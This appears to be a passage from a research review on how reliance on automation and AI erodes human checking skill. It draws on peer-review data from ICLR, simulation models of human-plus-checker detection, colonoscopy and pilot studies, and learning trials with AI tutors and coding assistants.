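Few workplaces publish both how much they produce and how much they check. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) does, because it posts its submissions and reviews online. Gan found that reviewed submissions grew from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while reviews grew from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper has had about four reviews since 2021, so by that count checking kept pace with submissions.

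The reviews didn't improve. Their average length fell from a peak of 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was only 404 in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Most of that drop had happened by the 2023 conference, which is early for generative AI to be the cause. Gan doesn't present the case as a causal test.

ICLR kept up with submissions partly by requiring, from 2025, that each one have an author registered to review. The rule didn't apply to area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan calculated that submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 in 2024 to 14.1 in 2025, even as the list of reviewers more than doubled. A combined count of reviewers and area chairs would have hidden this shortage. ICLR then recruited more area chairs, and its fact sheet (2026) lists 1,634, up from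 823, which brings the ratio back to about 12.

A count of reviews can also overstate how much checking people do. In a retrospective on its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) said there were too many reviews for human judgement alone to pick out the bad ones consistently. The organizers ran two AI-text detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. ICML 2026 barred some reviewers from using language models at all, but Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that 22.5 percent of those who answered a later survey admitted using one.

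Conferences can recruit only so many qualified reviewers from among their authors. ICLR estimates that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. For 2027, it capped the number of papers per author, with a limit of one for newcomers who submit without a qualified co-author. ICLR writes in its submission rules that growth "has begun to strain the review system". In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions for 2027 at about 60,000. If that figure is right, giving each submission four reviews would require 240,000 reviews, and everyone who reviewed in 2026 would have to write about 13 instead of about four.

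AI explains only part of this growth, much of which came before AI tools could write a plausible paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) also cautions that the 2026 totals don't show that any particular reviewer's load increased. ICLR is better evidence of how institutions respond to volume than of how AI affects them.

More mechanical checking would help, but ICLR does little of it. Gan classified about half of the submissions as resting on benchmark results, which someone could in principle check by rerunning the code. ICLR has people check these papers by reading them, just as it does papers that rest on mathematical proofs.

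### Measuring the skill to catch an error

An engineer with a free hour for every fix will still miss the errors she can't recognize. Gan and Gan measure her ability with the sensitivity index *d′* ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty fixes she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound fixes she rejects. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. If she catches half of the faulty fixes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones, her *d′* is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0.

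Suppose she becomes more suspicious and starts rejecting 20 percent of the sound fixes. With the same *d′* of 1.645, she would catch 79 percent of the faulty ones. An employer who looked only at caught errors would think her skill had greatly improved.

Working with an automated checker, she catches 91.1 percent at the original false-alarm rate, which gives a *d′* of 2.993. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared *d′* values of independent sources of evidence add together. Her own squared *d′* is 2.71 and the joint value is 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. A person without training in the task would have a squared *d′* of 0.25, so her trained skill accounts for the remaining 2.46 of her own value. The sum works only if she and the checker supply independent evidence and she makes full use of both. If she defers to the checker instead, the joint *d′* will be lower.

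Trained skill then changes from one period to the next by a simple rule:

skill next period = *q* × skill now + skill gained from practice and training

Here *q* is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. If *q* is 0.85, an engineer with a skill of 2.46 loses 0.37 each period and must regain that much to stay level. She could regain it through ordinary work, or through exercises if they teach the same skill.

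A gradual loss of skill can suddenly let more errors through. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers stop checking when their skill falls below a certain point. If an engineer's skill falls below that point, even the errors she could still have caught get through.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in how good their automated checker is. Each organization decides how much routine work its staff should keep doing by hand and how much extra training to buy, to minimize the combined cost of the manual work, the training and missed errors. The checker works well for a long time, then fails.

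| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Trained skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strong checker misses less than 1 percent of errors when the checker works, but nearly 80 percent when it fails. Its people then do hardly better than untrained staff, who would miss 87 percent.

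These organizations foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, but they still let skill decline because it is worth less when the checker is strong. By the model's formula, untrained staff with the weak checker would catch 47 percent of errors, and raising their skill to 5.12 would bring that to 87 percent. With the strong checker, the same increase in skill would raise detection only from 99.1 to 99.9 percent. Few managers would pay for that gain, and organizations cut hand work first because it costs more than the first hours of training.

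An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker, bearing only 30 percent of the harm reduces trained skill from 2.46 to 0.57 and detection at the moment of failure from 50 to 23 percent.

All these percentages are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The simulation assumes that staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period and reject 5 percent of sound work. The checker is down a fifth of the time, in long stretches, and gives the staff no information while it is down. Errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, and training takes effect one period after it starts. The 78.5 percent figure also assumes that the checker fails at the worst moment. Averaged over all the simulated interruptions, the strong-checker organization misses 72 percent of errors in the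 first period.

The direction of the result holds more widely than the exact numbers, but it has exceptions. If the checker is weak and staff may reject only 1 percent of sound work, improving the checker can make skill more valuable. Some tools also produce evidence that only an expert can interpret, so their users have a reason to maintain their skills. The simulation shows one way an excellent AI system could weaken oversight, but an employer would have to find out whether its own tools work that way.

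### How much skill to hold before a failure

Rebuilding starts at once in the simulation, but real training usually takes longer to help. The team in the earlier example needs a skill of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and waits four periods for new training to help. It therefore has to make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has, plus any it gains from training that began before the failure.

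| Round of decisions | Starts at 1 | Starts at 1.372 | Starts at 1.15, trainees add 0.2 in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.372 | 1.150 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.235 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 1.111 | 1.112 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The required starting level is 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, but trainees who are already close to finishing lower it, so the team in the last column can start at 1.15.

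The same arithmetic works with a detection target. To catch 90 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate without the checker, a team needs a *d′* of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926, which corresponds to a trained skill of 8.31. To still meet that target after the same four rounds, the team needs to start with a skill of 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4, which is enough to catch about 96 percent of errors at the outset. A team that has just passed a test at 90 percent is therefore not ready for a long outage.

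An easier response is to reject more work. If the strong-checker organization accepts a 20 percent false-alarm rate during the outage, it can catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent without any extra skill. But someone has to deal with the sound work it holds up.

### Whether people can go back

An employer who notices the loss might return to human work. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled when a whole population could do so. In the model, each person works either alone or with AI. The payoff from working alone depends on the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while the payoff from working with AI is the same for everyone. Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy peers with higher payoffs.

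A population of experts switches to AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than an expert's work, which is set at 1. Switching back is harder because a person who gives up AI in a fully dependent population starts with almost no skill, earns little at first and may go back to AI before anyone else wants to give it up. If relearning is slow, the population returns to working without AI only when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. If relearning is twice as fast, it returns when that value is below 0.49.

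The speed at which skill erodes does not affect these thresholds, because everyone has already lost the skill by then. Before that point, faster erosion makes it easier for a population to tip into dependence. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, full reliance and no reliance are both stable. With slow erosion, the tipping point between them is at about 71 percent adoption. It falls to 59 percent when skill erodes twice as fast and to 48 percent when it erodes four times as fast.

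A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte simulated populations in which people occasionally tried the other way of working at random. He raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. After a boost of 15 time units, every population went back to working mostly without AI, but after 17 units none did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a boost would have to last roughly four months to prevent that return.

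Average skill is a poor guide to the outcome. Populations with the same adoption and the same average skill can end in opposite states, because a unit of skill counts for about three times as much in someone who still works alone as in someone who uses AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a similar earlier model, also separates a population that is locked into AI from one whose skills have split between experts and people who depend on AI. An employer who tested ten engineers and reported only the mean score would miss that difference.

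Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and its workers differ only in their skill and their choice to use AI. A more serious limitation for oversight is that skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work in the main model. A good reviewer catches some of the AI's errors, so she has a reason to keep her skill that the simulated workers lack. Employers can also require people to practise, as some safety regulators do, instead of waiting for them to copy a successful colleague. The model is most useful for distinguishing how fast a skill fades from how fast it can be relearned. If a skill fades slowly but takes years to relearn, an employer would have plenty of time to act but very little chance to recover it once lost.

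### If AI checks better than people do

AI may be a better checker than people, in which case it may not matter that people catch fewer errors. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged to be unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. Other comparisons are less one-sided. In one that King and Worthington cite, covering 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more varied and detailed points than ChatGPT did. Still, an organization can reasonably trust a strong AI checker.

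Gan and Gan's simulation partly supports the objection. Over the long run, including outages, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0 percent. If all errors do equal harm and arrive at a steady rate, the organization with the strong checker is better off despite the skill it lost.

During outages, however, the strong-checker organization misses 41.3 percent and the other only 23.0 percent. The two would do equally well if errors were about 2.7 times as common or as harmful during an outage as at other times, and neither organization had planned for this. The on-call engineer could easily face that ratio, since the change that breaks a checker may also introduce bugs. An attacker would wait for the outage. So the objection holds for errors that are scattered and easy to correct, but fails where a single outage can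 do enough harm to outweigh years of better average performance.

Even then, the organization does not have to rely on human skill, because a second automated checker that keeps working can replace the first. In the same model, a backup as good as the weak checker would raise the strong-checker organization's detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to about 53 percent. A backup as good as the medium checker would raise it to about 84 percent, more than the 75 percent that the best-practised staff achieve alone. If the target were only 50 percent, the weaker backup would leave almost nothing for trained people to add. An organization that can safely postpone the decision or suspend the service may not need to keep people in reserve either.

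To be independent, the backup must stay up when the main checker goes down, which three rival AI services failed to do on 3 September 2026. It must also make different mistakes, because two models that rely on the same faulty reference will approve the same faulty fix. A checker can also lose accuracy without anyone noticing, because the software it checks has changed. To detect this, somebody must test it on cases whose right answers are known by other means. If people supply those answers, the organization still needs some people who can judge the work without the checker.

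Where a human reserve is needed, it may not cost much. In the simulation, requiring the ability to catch at least half of the errors at all times would raise the strong-checker organization's costs by about 15 percent. The other two organizations already meet this requirement, so their costs would not change.

### What the indices leave out

Anyone who wanted to use these models to predict missed errors in a real workplace would need the following quantities.

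| Quantity | What it determines | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per checker, and time per check | Share checked | Work records |
| Share of checking that software can do | How much extra volume matters | Trial runs of the software |
| Unaided hit and false-alarm rates | Checking skill | Tests with planted errors |
| The checker's own *d′* | How much is lost when it fails | The same test cases |
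| Share of skill that survives each period | How fast the reserve shrinks | Repeated tests of the same people |
| Practice still done, and what it adds | Whether skill holds steady | Work records and repeated tests |
| Time needed to train or retrain | Size of the reserve, chance of recovery | Training records |
| Frequency and length of failures, and errors during them | How often the reserve matters | Incident records |
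| Overlap between the mistakes of different checkers | Whether a backup can replace people | Joint tests on the same cases |

Exposure indices include none of these, though a few of their inputs are distantly related. Heavy automated use of Claude for a task suggests that people are practising it less, and O\*NET's Job Zones suggest how long a newcomer needs to prepare. But an occupation's exposure score would be the same whether its workers kept 99 percent or 60 percent of their skill each year.

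Some of the gaps would be easy to fill, since many employers already record how many fixes they ship and how long their services are down. Skill is harder to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures the square of *d′* with a standard error of about 0.8, while the medium-checker organization would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice. The test would be too imprecise to detect a single engineer's loss, so researchers have to pool many people or wait several periods between tests. The predictions depend most on the survival rate, and the nearest real measurements come from doctors and pilots who worked with automation and then had to do without it.

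## Evidence on experienced professionals: medicine and aviation

Researchers have measured how well doctors who look for growths in the bowel and pilots of automated airliners perform when they have to work without automation. Both jobs resemble checking AI output in one important way, since they require noticing that something is wrong.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist draws a camera back through the patient's large intestine and looks for growths called polyps. The polyps of most concern are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyze the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

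### Three colonoscopy studies

The debate began with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 47 percent lower).

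Results differed at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. Endoscopists whose detection rate was at least 25 percent before the AI was installed kept up a higher rate in the rooms without it. Those with lower initial rates showed no significant change in those rooms.

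*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the six endoscopists who had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was withdrawn. None of these differences was statistically significant.

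The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. The final rate was higher than the first mostly because the doctors who did most of the final colonoscopies had found more polyps from the start. If every doctor had returned to their original rate, the group would have scored about 35.8 percent in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues found almost no difference between the first and last phases once they allowed for who did each procedure.

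| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after AI arrived, from existing records | Rooms with and without AI, followed over time | Before, during and after AI use |
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | January 2021 to December 2023 | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Centres | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less so |
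| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

The Oslo researcher Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the Japanese result reassuring but points out that the team included developers of the AI system.

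Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that there were only 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and that these averaged 20 millimetres across, too big for the AI to make much difference. The team suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but it also weakens the reassuring result, because if sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, doctors had more to find there, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

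### Different patients and busier clinics

Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed capacity, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors rushed or tired.

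The mix of patients changed too. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both sex and age, but grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. If the patients in the older group were mostly in their seventies before and in their sixties after, the adjustment would miss that difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some distortion of this kind is likely. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

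A detection rate can't separate these explanations because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, makes this objection in Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025). Suppose 40 percent of the patients in the first period had an adenoma. Doctors who detected adenomas in 28.4 percent of them would have caught 71 percent of the cases. The fall to 22.4 percent could mean that doctors caught only 56 percent of cases in the second period, if adenomas were equally common, or that they still caught 71 percent but only 31.5 percent of the new patients had an adenoma.

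In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4 percent if nothing else had changed. Different patients or busier schedules would lower detection both with and without AI, but so would a general drop in the doctors' vigilance, so the lower rate doesn't show which was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that if AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI exaggerate how much it helps.

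Chance may also have contributed. Detection fell at all four centres, but it fell most at the two that had started highest, one of which dropped 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 percent. An unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls.

### Effort or skill

Even if the whole drop was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The endoscopists did 795 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, so they had more than four-fifths as much unaided practice as before. When they used AI, they still steered the camera and watched the screen. Hulleman doubts that anyone loses in three months a skill that took 26 years to build. If the detection rate had kept falling by a fifth every three months, it would have reached about 11 percent within a year, but no similar decline occurred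 in Japan over three years.

A change in attention could happen much faster. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the Polish study, told NPR that he and his colleagues may be "subconsciously waiting for the green box" that marks a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, but it doesn't show that the habit persists once the AI is off, as it would have to in order to explain the Polish result. Hulleman helped lead a study in which non-experts did worse at reading mammograms if they knew they could call on AI by pressing a button, but the Polish doctors didn't have that option on days without AI.

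van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more benign version, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the hidden folds of the bowel. In their view, this is only unsafe if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

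As with the engineer who approves a bad fix, researchers need a test to tell lost skill from a lapse in attention. They could show doctors recorded colonoscopies with a known number of adenomas and give them a strong incentive to find every one. Using recordings would also remove the problem of changing patients.

### What the Norwegian trial could have missed

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any loss might have faded during the months of the final phase. If so, the Norwegian result is encouraging about recovery but is weaker evidence of what happens on the first day of an outage.

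The studies also used different measures, as the Norwegian one ignored adenomas under 5 millimetres. A doctor who began to overlook only tiny adenomas would therefore score worse in the Polish study but the same in the Norwegian one. The Polish data are consistent with doctors missing only tiny adenomas, because the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. But those rates are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a change.

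The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and used it poorly. If so, their results are weak evidence about the effects of relying on AI.

The trial could have missed a modest loss. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after AI than before (confidence interval: 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher). This is compatible with the detection rate falling to about 23 percent or rising to about 31 percent. The interval also overlaps with the one from the Polish study. If both studies had measured the same thing and the true effect were identical, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time. The two results are therefore less contradictory than the headlines "deskilling" and "no deskilling"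 suggest.

In their reply to van de Sande and others, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly treats the Polish finding as a signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. This seems right. The three studies count against a rapid and lasting collapse of skill in doctors who still do many procedures unaided. None of them included doctors who had used AI for every patient for years, so we can't draw conclusions about that group from them. The Polish and Japanese doctors did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, and the Norwegians used it for months rather than years.

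Doctors who learn with AI from the start are a separate case. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reported that those who had trained with it performed better later, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with heavy automation for much longer than doctors. An autopilot steers, and a flight management computer follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and took away different systems in turn. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

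The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever switched off all the automation to keep in practice. When all 16 flew the arrival that way, they strayed from the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed seven of 48 speed targets and five of 48 altitude targets, compared with four and one on autopilot, but these differences could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons on the ground. All of them had trained thoroughly on beacons early in their careers, but none still practised with them.

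| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

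The last test most resembles checking an AI's work. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lags | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| One heading indicator is wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings are wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

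The pilots noticed that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but correctly diagnosed the problem in only 37. Even so, 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude. Fifteen followed the false airspeed until they got a stall warning, and half of the pilots triggered it at least four times. Similarly, an on-call engineer could see that an AI's fix looks strange and still approve it because she can't work out why.

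Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began to use automation, so the experiment can't prove that they lost any skill. The case for loss is fairly strong in navigation, where all 16 reported solid early training. It is weaker for diagnosing faults, because some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unfamiliar ones. Pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

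Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, their minds were on something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who follow closely what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who let it run lose them. If that is right, how people supervise an AI system matters as much as how much work they give it. But the study had only 16 pilots, and it is just as plausible that people prone to distraction make more mistakes whether or not they have lost any skill.

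### Which skills fade fastest

Evidence that pilots retain manual skills better than cognitive ones predates the glass cockpit. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures.

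The pattern extends beyond aviation. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and others, which found that people lose unused skills faster when the task is mental or demands accuracy than when it is physical. Checking an AI's output is usually both mental and demanding of accuracy, so it is the kind of skill that fades faster. However, research on skill decay mostly concerns people who stopped doing a task altogether. Someone who reviews AI output all day still gets some practice, and we can't infer from the meta-analysis how much that helps.

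Knowledge of the automation itself can also fade. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work and interact seemed more vulnerable than other kinds of knowledge. Gathering information, putting it together and making estimates seemed to suffer more than planning or communicating. With only eight pilots in each group, the findings are tentative, and Lubold and colleagues add that time away was not the only cause. The findings still suggest a risk in expecting staff to step in after a long break, because supervising a machine depends on knowing how it behaves.

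### Recent practice and long experience

Employers often choose senior people as the fallback for automation, assuming that long experience protects them from losing their skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested that assumption by having 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a test scenario, using only the basic instruments. The sample included captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, so they get much less practice at landing than short-haul pilots.

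The type of fleet predicted performance best, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flying experience, experience on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school. Gan and Gan cite an earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and others that also linked manual handling to recent flying.

The two teams measured different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that hand control survives. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far pilots deviated from the ideal approach path, which picks up much smaller lapses. A pilot can become less precise long before becoming unsafe, so a workplace that records only serious failures could overlook the early stages of a decline.

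Haslbeck and Hoermann tested each pilot once, and airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of making fewer flights. But it is the largest of these pilot studies, and its result is consistent with theirs. Long-haul and short-haul pilots belong to the same occupation, so any exposure score based on job titles would be the same for both and would miss differences between them.

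### Accountants without their software

Evidence from offices is scarce. The best-known case concerns accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. The system was conventional software, not AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of the group by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team, which found that when the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several of their routine tasks.

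In the accounting case, people handed over a task completely for many years, which did not happen in the colonoscopy studies. The accountants forgot how to do routine work that sounds easy to pick up again, even though they were supposed to know it best. This is a single case, though, and it doesn't show how often such forgetting happens or how quickly the skill was lost. Nobody has shown that the accountants also became worse at spotting errors in the system's output, but an accountant who no longer knows how to produce a figure will probably struggle to see that it is wrong.

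### What workers believe about their skills

Surveys are much easier to run than tests and attract a lot of attention. Lenharo cites a June 2026 survey in which 70 percent of American nurses and 77 percent of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports, based on field observations and a survey of pilots, that manual flying skills are declining even among experienced instructors. One participant in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey of staff who give emergency medical advice remotely, predicted that AI "makes tele-emergency physicians lazy and causes them to lose skills".

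Survey answers about skill loss are useful for learning where people feel at risk, and pilots may know things about their colleagues that no simulator test has captured. But these answers don't measure whether skills have declined. Physicians may fear losing skills they still have, and news coverage of the Polish study may have made them more worried.

Professionals can also overestimate their skills. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had remained highly skilled, but on all five manoeuvres they performed below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate. If an employer had asked these pilots whether they were ready to take over, they would have said yes.

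## Evidence on learners and the supply of future experts

The endoscopists and pilots had learned most of what they knew before anyone tested them without automation. People who start work today may use AI from their first week and never gain the skill. To detect this, researchers compare people who learn with AI to similar people who learn without it. The most convincing studies assign AI access at random and later test everyone without AI.

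### Answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about 50 classes at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions.

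During practice, GPT Base raised pupils' grades by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17 percent lower than pupils who never had it, while the GPT Tutor group did not do detectably worse. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both AI groups were learning far more than the rest of the class.

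Both tutors ran on GPT-4. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that they differed only in their instructions and safeguards, which any chatbot company could copy. An exposure index would give pupils' maths exercises the same score whichever tutor they used.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults on a skill much closer to the on-call engineer's. The research came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The 52 participants already knew the programming language Python, and more than half had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

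Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this gap as 17 percent, but it is closer to 15 percent of the marks. The average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group also hadn't been significantly faster at the task before the quiz, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

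The quiz covered concepts, code reading and debugging (identifying and diagnosing errors), and the gap was largest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the sample is small, so the result needs replication. If it is replicated, AI takes away the practice that learners most need for checking its work.

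Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
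| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

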